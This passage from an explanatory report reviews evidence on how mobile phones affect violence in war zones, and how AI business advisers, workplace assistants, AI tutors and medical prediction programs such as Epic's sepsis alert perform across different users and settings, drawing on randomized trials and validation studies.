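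Perishability isn't enough on its own. Some farmers in the Maharashtra trial grew perishable crops such as tomatoes and still did not get significantly better prices on average. The most likely reason is that they already knew roughly what their crops were worth, or had little choice of where to sell.

### Institutions and existing alternatives

A tip about a bomb reduces violence only if soldiers can act on it, just as knowing the price at another beach helps a fisherman only if he can land his catch there. Phones also change less when people already have another way to communicate. Shapiro and Siegel argue that in areas with good transport and little policing, such as the Niger Delta, rebels could organise fairly safely without phones, so mobile coverage may mainly help the government. They expect coverage to increase violence in Syria, where rebels found it harder to communicate and the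 government was less able to target them precisely.

Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that governments and donors may want to subsidise phone networks in war zones, since a tower in Iraq cost only $50,000 to $200,000, but only where security forces are highly capable. But conditions can change after the towers are built. If a foreign army leaves, civilians may lose their reason to inform on insurgents, who can still coordinate by phone.

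Markets may also influence how phones affect violence. Ackermann and colleagues found that mobile coverage increased conflict less where economic growth, estimated from night-time lights, was faster, possibly because people with better-paid work have more to lose by fighting. But Pierskalla and Hollenbach cite a study of Iraq and the Philippines that found the opposite of what this explanation implies, so better markets may not offset the risk.

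## AI advice for business owners and workers

An AI adviser can answer questions about almost any part of a business, whereas a text message with crop prices gives a farmer one piece of information. But the adviser's user still has to decide which suggestions to follow. In a trial in Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have hurt small businesses that were already doing badly, and it may have helped those doing well. Most studies of AI in customer service and office work have instead found that weaker workers gain the most.

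### The trial in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 640 Kenyan small business owners, recruited through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and most made between $15 and $340 a month. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

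A randomly chosen 322 of the owners got access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023). It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The trial ran from May to November 2023, with three surveys before the adviser became available and four in the two months afterwards. 97% of the owners completed all four later surveys.

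The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index and measured the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely results vary between businesses. They had planned in advance to compare owners whose earlier performance was above the median with those below it.

| Owners | Effect of access | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
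| All | +0.05 SD | −0.06 to +0.16 | Not detectable |
| Below the median | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above the median | +0.19 SD | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| Difference | 0.27 SD | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average effect of 0.05 SD is the midpoint between a loss for the weaker half of owners and a possible gain for the stronger half. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10%, a possible gain of over 15% and a difference of over 0.20 SD. The loss is better established than the gain, because the interval for weaker owners runs from a loss of about 13% to a loss of 3%, while the interval for stronger owners runs from a loss of about 2% to a gain of 30%.

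The difference is probably not due to chance. Earlier performance was one of only three features that Otis and colleagues had chosen in advance to test. The other two, gender and previous use of ChatGPT, made no clear difference. After correcting for the three tests, they report a p-value of 0.03 for earlier performance. The results were weaker when they put earnings on a scale similar to a logarithm, but they argue that this scale exaggerates small changes in businesses that earn almost nothing. That argument is reasonable, but the finding still depends somewhat on the choice of scale.

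### Similar advice, different choices

The weaker and stronger owners used the adviser in much the same way. About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asked it at least one question, and the median owner in each group sent about nine messages. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from owners' messages whether they were in the stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the adviser's answers.

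Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. When the surveys asked about recent changes to the business, 41% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising. Access to the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points, but it caused no such rise among stronger owners. Stronger owners were more likely to describe unusual changes and to credit the AI for them. One found another power source to use during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

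Otis and colleagues also published two complete conversations. In one, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did and was losing customers. The seller asked for more detail about flexible pricing, and the adviser suggested, among other things, a free litre with every ten and occasional two-for-one offers. These could easily wipe out the profit on milk that now cost more to buy. In the other, a fast-food owner from the stronger half objected that a more distinctive menu would raise costs and drive away low-income customers. The adviser then suggested cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. Two conversations prove little, but they show how much can depend on whether the user questions the advice.

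Discounts and advertising are unlikely to be the whole explanation. About 53% of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned them, but so did 55% of stronger owners without it. These changes do not harm every business, though they may be riskier for one with little money to spare. Owners also chose which suggestions to follow, so the results cannot show that particular choices caused the losses. Stronger owners may have judged the advice better or had more money to carry out a good idea.

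In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. In a later analysis, they found no clear difference between the questions weaker and stronger owners asked, but the estimated effects stayed almost the same. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence about why.

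### Would a better model remove the harm?

GPT-4 is well out of date, and current models give much better advice. Whether this would protect weaker owners depends on how many of the suggestions are good and how well owners choose between them. Suppose that a suggestion that suits the business raises profit by *G* percent and an unsuitable one lowers it by *L* percent. If an owner follows one suggestion, and *q* is the probability that it is suitable, the expected percentage change in profit is

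$$E=qG-(1-q)L$$

If *G* and *L* are both 20 and three in ten suggestions are suitable, an owner who picks at random loses 8% on average, while an owner who picks a suitable one nine times in ten gains 16%. If a better model makes six in ten suggestions suitable, the owner who picks at random gains 4% on average, still much less than the more careful owner.

A better model would probably help. The researchers had instructed the adviser to learn about a business before making suggestions, but in both published conversations it answered the first question with a list. A current model would be more likely to ask what the milk seller paid per litre and check whether giving away a litre left any profit. It could also recommend one course of action and explain why the others were worse. Otis and colleagues think that better instructions for the model, or more training for its users, might reduce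 or even reverse the losses.

The AI adviser had only the information that owners typed in. Even a better model can't predict from that whether a rival stall will match a price cut, and the owner may not know either. If weaker owners mainly lacked money, better ideas would help them only if those ideas were cheap to carry out. More convincing advice could also persuade people to take bigger risks. Warnings do not seem to be enough, because the researchers had already told owners that the advice might be wrong and to think carefully about what to implement.

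A better model would probably reduce the harm, since some of the advice was poor in ways that current models can avoid, but it is less likely to close the gap between the two groups. Repeating the trial would no longer give a clear answer, because many owners in the comparison group, and their competitors, may now use AI too.

### Customer support and taxi driving

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 30 to 34% for new or less skilled agents and small for the most experienced. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs that the assistant spread the best agents' methods, which would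 explain why those agents had little to gain.

Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan. A technology company gave about 500 drivers an app that suggested routes where they were likely to find customers. Using the app cut the time drivers spent looking for their next passenger by 5% on average. The reduction was 7% for drivers who had previously been slower at finding customers and about zero for the others.

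Drivers decided when to turn the app on, rather than being randomly assigned to use it. They tended to turn it on when customers were scarce, so the average search was longer with the app (15.6 minutes) than without it (11.7). The 5% estimate appears only after adjusting for the driver, the district, the date and the hour. The researchers got similar results when they predicted app use from outside influences, such as whether the previous passenger had taken the driver to an unfamiliar area.

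Having access to the app also had a much smaller effect than using it. Drivers had it on in only 5% of searches, so access probably reduced their total search time by about 0.3%. The University of Tokyo notes that many less skilled drivers never used the app, although they had the most to gain.

### Alibaba's customer service

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a four-week randomized trial in early 2024 with 5,940 customer-service agents at Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. All the agents had less than a year's experience. An AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and agents could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

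Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. The effects varied with the ratings agents had received before the trial:

| Agents by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Change in customer rating |
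|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | Not significant |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

Speed increased most among agents with middling ratings, even though the lowest-rated agents used the assistant most. But each group's estimate covers only about a fifth of the agents. Judging by the precision of the overall result, the middle group's gain is about two standard errors larger than the top group's but only 1.3 standard errors larger than the bottom group's, so chance could easily explain the gap between the middle and bottom groups.

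The changes in ratings look too large. Agents had only about 30 ratings each in the four weeks before the trial, so some agents in the lowest fifth had probably just been unlucky and would have improved anyway. Similar agents without the assistant should have improved for the same reason, so the estimated effect should be smaller than the improvement among agents who had it. But the two are almost identical, at 0.81 and 0.80. Taken literally, the estimates also imply that if everyone used the assistant in every chat, the agents rated worst before the trial would average about 4.3 and those rated best about 2.5. The assistant probably did narrow the gap in ratings, but by less than the table suggests.

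Separate evidence suggests that the AI assistant disrupted the best agents' work. Those who used it took about 9% longer in total to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led these agents, who typically handled several chats at once, to switch between customers more often. This explanation is tentative because the increase in time spent on other chats is significant only at the 10% level.

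### Education and skill in using AI

A trial by Cruces and colleagues, supported by the Inter-American Development Bank's research network, tested whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business and a short report. They had to explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution. A randomly selected group could use an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4.1 and already had the report.

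The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (SD) among less educated participants and by 0.83 SD among more educated participants, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.55 to 0.14 SD. Most people who used the assistant copied its full text into their answers, and less educated people did so more often. More educated people gave it more detailed instructions, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

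All participants then answered questions about the same case without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not, so some of the benefit lasted at least a few minutes. This gain was much smaller than the gain while using the assistant, and more educated participants still scored higher.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, looked at a different kind of skill, the ability to use AI well. They had 179 students at Texas A&M University spend three days learning how AI language models work, either with ChatGPT alone or with any resources except such models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam, and the other group averaged 48%. The benefit did not clearly depend on students' grades or prior knowledge, but it was larger for those who were better at writing prompts and checking the answers.

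That result needs more support. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the time of the exam. Anand and Idan also don't make clear how they measured skill in using AI. They list it among the things students rated in a survey, but later say they inferred it from behaviour. In Kenya, owners who already used ChatGPT every week did not benefit noticeably more than others, although frequent use is not the same as skill.

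### When users have to judge the advice

One explanation for these results is that AI helps weaker performers more when the task is narrow and they can follow the advice as given, and helps stronger performers more when they have to judge the advice. A new support agent can send a good reply without knowing why it is good, but a shopkeeper with two dozen suggestions has to work out which would suit the shop.

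| Study | What users did with the advice | Who gained more | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues | Chose between many suggestions | Stronger owners | Yes |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Used help with customers' problems | Weaker agents | Yes |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Followed a route | Weaker drivers | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | Sent or edited a message | Middle agents for speed, weaker ones for ratings | Partly |
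| Cruces and colleagues | Copied or adapted an answer | Less educated people | Only partly, since the task was broad |
| Anand and Idan | Questioned and checked explanations | People skilled in using AI | Partly |

Participants in the Argentine task had to diagnose a problem and invent a solution, so the task was not narrow. But the AI assistant had all the information it needed, and its answer was usually good enough to copy. Among people who relied on it heavily, those who spent little time on the task scored as well as those who spent longer. The AI adviser in Kenya had far less information about each business. Whether the AI has the relevant facts may therefore matter more than how narrow the task is.

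The Alibaba results are harder to explain by the quality of advice alone. The best agents used 19.7% of suggestions when the AI's diagnosis matched the one they eventually recorded and 15.5% when it did not. The worst-rated agents used 40.4% and 37.0%. The best agents were hardly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and the drop in their ratings probably had more to do with how the assistant changed their routine.

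Anand and Idan's result supports the idea that judgement matters, but the students with better judgement were not those with the best grades. A simple list of topics to study in order also gave students more consistent results. Beginners who had the list averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for those who used ChatGPT without it, and students with little skill in using AI seemed to benefit most. These differences suggest that structure can partly replace judgement, though they are only weakly significant.

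Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of a university debating competition in which stronger participants gained more from AI, which fits the explanation. They also cite three trials with 4,867 software developers in which less experienced developers gained more, and a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Developers usually have to check the code that AI writes, so the explanation fits the larger study but not the trials, unless the trials involved simpler tasks.

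An explanation is also easy to fit to results already seen, especially when "weaker" means low profits in one study and less schooling in another. A better test would give some struggling business owners a long list of AI suggestions and others a single recommendation from a model with access to their accounts and local prices. If judgement is the problem, the single recommendation should help much more than the list. If the problem is a lack of money, the single recommendation should make little difference unless it is cheap to carry out.

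## AI tutors in different schools

In three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, maths scores rose in Sierra Leone and rose slightly in Tennessee, while final grades fell at the University of Maryland. The trials differed in almost everything that might explain the different results, including the students' ages, the teachers' role, the tutor's design and what students would have done without it.

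### Performing well with AI and learning from it

A student with an AI tutor can solve more problems without learning more, since the tutor may do most of the thinking. So it matters whether researchers measure *assisted performance* (how well students do with access to AI) or *unassisted learning* (what they can do afterwards without it).

Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured both assisted performance and learning in a trial with Turkish high school students, who practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. According to Ramirez (2026), students with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group had a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. They did 127% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and about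 as well on the exam.

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. The few who mainly had AI write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no advantage in the essays they wrote alone a week later. That group probably contained fewer than ten people, and they chose to use AI that way, so this is weak evidence about whether delegating writing to AI harms learning.

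### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and the education organisation Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools. Of the 48 maths classes in the trial, 24 were chosen at random within each school to use Gemini's Guided Learning mode, which mostly responds with questions and rarely gives students solutions. These classes used it in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other 24 continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers in the Gemini classes set the goals and wrote the opening prompts. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class discussed what it had learned.

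The Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours of use, more than the 12 that Google requested. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The estimated effect was 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the year group to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large.

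Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. The figure is high partly because students in low- and middle-income countries typically progress slowly. In the comparison classes, scores rose by only 0.007 SD between the two tests.

Stronger students gained more. By the report's estimates, a student who started 1 SD below average gained about 0.06 SD, and one who started 1 SD above gained about 0.45 SD. Google's researchers suspect that weak reading holds some students back, but students' gains did not vary noticeably with their reading scores.

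The difference between grades was even larger, though the researchers report it only in an appendix. Gemini's estimated effect was a loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7 and a gain of 0.35 SD in grade 8. The researchers had planned to look at each grade, and the gap is about three standard errors, so it is hard to dismiss. But only 16 classes were in grade 7, and standard errors from so few classes are often too small. The grade 7 loss may well be noise, but almost all the evidence for a gain comes from grade 8.

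### An optional tutor in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in 18 middle schools who were behind in maths and attended extra sessions. In each school, the study randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with maths exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions. In 14 of the 18 schools, at least some of these usual sessions also used practice software, but without an AI tutor.

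Students practised for about 30 minutes a week but seldom asked Khanmigo for help. Although 96% tried it, the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

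Scores on the district's regular maths test rose by 0.06 standard deviations (SD) per school year, with a standard error of 0.035. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more. These figures include students who did well enough to leave the sessions. The estimated gain for a student who attended for the whole second year was 0.14 SD.

Each hour on Khan Academy with the AI tutor available raised scores by about 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.005 to 0.009 in an earlier study of the site without the tutor. The exercises therefore seem to explain the gain, and the tutor may have added nothing. The maths test that measured the gain also determined which exercises students received, so the gain might be smaller on a different test.

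### A university tutor that few students used

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors and their 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, so the trial mostly compared similar classes with and without the assistant.

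Where instructors taught sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, access lowered grades by 0.29 SD, an effect significant only at the 10% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

These are large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. If the assistant harmed only its users, their scores would have to fall by about 1.9 SD to produce an average fall of 0.29 SD across all students with access. That would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which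 is not believable.

Most of the estimate must therefore come from something other than use of the assistant. The offer itself could have changed behaviour, for instance by making students feel free to use ChatGPT for coursework. Liu and colleagues say that the results depend on the wider AI environment, since students in both groups could use other chatbots. Chance differences between instructors seem at least as likely an explanation. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could lower the average, and an instructor who set fewer online quizzes would lower recorded participation.

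The assistant also did little tutoring. It answered questions directly unless an instructor switched it to tutoring mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term.

### What could explain the different results

De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran another trial in Nigeria, with 759 students. Teachers guided students through after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. Google's researchers cite the trial as evidence that AI tools can support students effectively, although some of the benefit may have come from the extra time spent on English.

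| Trial | Students | Who directed the use of AI | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Grades 7–8 | Teachers | Ordinary lessons | Separate maths test | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Grades 6–8, behind in maths | Mostly students | Extra sessions, often with other software | District maths test | +0.06 SD a year |
| Maryland | Undergraduates | Students | Similar courses, with other chatbots available | Final grades | −0.29 to −0.37 SD |
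| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | High school | Students, in set sessions | Practice without AI | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Turkey, hints only | High school | Students, in set sessions | Practice without AI | Exam without AI | No clear change |
| Nigeria | School students | Teachers | Students outside the programme | English and other skills | Gain |

Part of the difference may be chance. The effects in Sierra Leone and Tennessee differ by about 0.20 SD, with a standard error of about 0.12, so the true effects could be the same. The Maryland result is further from the others, but it is the hardest to attribute to AI.

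The choice of test can reverse a result. In Turkey, the ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems but lowered them on the exam. Final grades are a doubtful measure of learning because they depend on the instructor and often include coursework. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) instead used assessments designed to prevent AI use, mostly supervised exams on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). But the instructors in that trial had designed their own AI tools, so it differed from Maryland in more than its tests.

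A tutor should add more where students would otherwise learn little, which fits the large gain in Sierra Leone and the small one in Tennessee. Trials that only compare AI with human tutors don't measure the gain over having no tutor. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students in five British schools solved 66.2% of new problems after help from an AI whose messages human tutors checked, and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. Oreopoulos and Low put the average benefit of tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, so an AI that only matched a human tutor could still be very useful to a student who had neither. *StudentBench* (2026) made this easier to judge by including a group with no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

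**Teacher supervision.** Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, whereas students in Tennessee and Maryland could ignore the tutor. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, reports large gains from stronger support for using Khan Academy in an Indian field experiment where every school already had the software. Yet a research brief discussed in Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight of AI tutors raises engagement but not achievement. Supervision probably matters most when it changes what students do with the tutor, not just how long they use it.

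Teachers can also use AI badly. In a trial described by the education think tank FutureEd, students became less motivated when their teachers were given an AI assistant, and students of teachers who were already weaker also scored lower on final exams. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, teachers said Gemini had improved their knowledge and lesson planning.

The Turkish trial is the best evidence that the tutor's design matters, because only the tutor differed between the two AI groups. But withholding answers was not enough in Tennessee, where students mostly did not use the tutor. It may not always be necessary either. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), some university students had an AI tutor from the start, while others had to read by themselves first. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 SD better.

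A tutor's design may also affect who benefits. An AI tutor that adjusted the order of problems raised scores on a handwritten exam by 0.15 standard deviations in a trial described in AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*. Beginners gained most, the opposite of the pattern in Sierra Leone.

**Age.** Undergraduates did worse with AI in Maryland but better in the trial at 19 universities and in Contractor and Reyes's experiment. Students of similar ages had quite different results in Sierra Leone and Tennessee, and so did students in neighbouring grades within Sierra Leone. Age may change the size of the effect, but it can't by itself explain why the effect was positive in some studies and negative in others.

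### A trial that could separate the causes

Suppose each of these features simply added a fixed amount to a tutor's effect. The effect in trial *j* would be

$$E_j=a+b_1S_j+b_2C_j+b_3D_j+b_4A_j+b_5T_j$$

where *S* is supervision, *C* the comparison group, *D* the tutor's design, *A* age and *T* the test. There are six unknown numbers. Five trials provide five equations, or six if the two Turkish tutors count separately, and the trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria are so alike that they provide nearly the same equation twice. Many different explanations would therefore fit perfectly even if every estimate were exact. In reality the estimates are noisy, the trials also differ in subject and country, and a feature such as supervision may matter only with certain tutors.

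A better trial would vary the features separately. Researchers could randomly assign classes to one of four versions of the same AI tutor:

| | Tutor gives hints | Tutor gives answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher leads the session** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Students use it if they want** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the top row with the bottom row would give the average effect of supervision, and comparing the columns would give the effect of the tutor's design. Two more groups, one with ordinary lessons and one with practice software but no AI, would show how much the results depend on what the tutor is compared with. Every student would take the same handwritten test without devices at the end of the course and again a few months later. Researchers would also record scores on the practice problems to see whether assisted performance predicted what students remembered.

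Nobody can randomly assign age or the quality of a country's schools, so a trial of AI tutors would have to include younger and older students in places with strong and weak teaching. It would also have to use the same treatment groups and comparable tests in each place. Differences in results between places could still have several causes, but a different tutor or type of test would not be one of them.

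Such a trial would need many more classes than the 48 in the Sierra Leone trial. If classes varied as much as they did there, detecting an average supervision effect of 0.15 SD with 80% probability would take about 220 classes across the four AI groups. Detecting a 0.15 SD difference in that effect between the two tutor designs would take about 890. Researchers could use fewer classes by assigning tutor designs to individual students rather than whole classes, but they would then have to stop classmates from sharing answers.

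## Medical AI moved from one clinic or hospital to another

Developers usually test a medical AI program at a few hospitals before many others start using it. A program that did well in those tests can be less accurate elsewhere because the patients, equipment and daily routine are different. Even when its results are correct, they can do less good if less treatment is available for the people it identifies.

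### Disease frequency and the value of an alert

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it doesn't flag. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of patients who have the disease, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct. Suppose two clinics each screen 1,000 patients with the same program, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

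| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 90 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 8% |

The program is equally accurate in both clinics, but staff in the second get 11 false alerts for every real case and may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can calculate this ratio before buying the program, but the result will be wrong if sensitivity and specificity also change from place to place.

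### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic patient records to American hospitals, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike PPV, it does not depend directly on how common the disease is.

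Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction program on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the alert level they studied, the program flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after doctors had acted. On that stricter test, the program might have scored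 lower at Epic's own test hospitals too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested a different program at a single health system and found that its ability to pick out patients with sepsis, the share of its alerts that were correct and how early it gave warning all varied substantially with the definition.

According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that doctors and nurses should use a higher alert threshold. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but even more missed cases. It would not change the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

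### Why the alert worked better at some hospitals

Lyons and colleagues (2023) applied the program to more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in one network, so differences between studies can't explain the spread in their results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for each hospital.

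| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The program predicted sepsis less well at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill. For example, a fast pulse is much less noticeable in someone having chemotherapy than in a healthy 40-year-old.

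*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements it examined differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Part of that difference may reflect how many patients each department had.

The data cover 800,000 visits but only nine hospitals, so they are weaker evidence about why hospitals differ than the number of visits suggests. The correlation between sepsis frequency and AUROC in the table is about −0.8, but only −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Those two hospitals probably differ from the others in many ways, so it is hard to say which feature of their patients matters. Even at the best hospitals, the AUROC was 0.72, below the range Epic had reported. Differences between patients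 therefore seem to explain much of the variation between hospitals, but not the whole gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's.

### The second version of the sepsis alert

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a newer international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

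In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand. The original version ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table shows the new version's results when each health system set the threshold to catch 60% of cases.

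| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and the program had recognised it just as well, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

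Hospitals also can't safely copy each other's settings. Emory catches 60% of cases with a threshold score of 37, but Michigan has to set its threshold at 14 to catch the same share. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold.

Wong and colleagues think the type of sepsis explains some of the variation. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, and sepsis that patients develop before they reach hospital is usually easier to predict. But Michigan and Oregon were also the two specialist centres, with sicker patients who stayed longer, and four health systems are too few to separate the effects of these features.

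The program's performance also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood tests. In the first hour of a visit, its scores are reliable only if the patient's blood count is back from the laboratory. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count result, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. The alert caught 60% of the remaining cases at both hospitals, but if the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital could narrow this gap by running blood tests faster, without changing the program.

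### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Google's program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had trouble mainly because of conditions in the clinics that used it. Thailand had roughly 1,500 eye doctors for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, often far away. Confirming a diagnosis could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. The program had been 90% accurate in the laboratory and could give a result in ten minutes.

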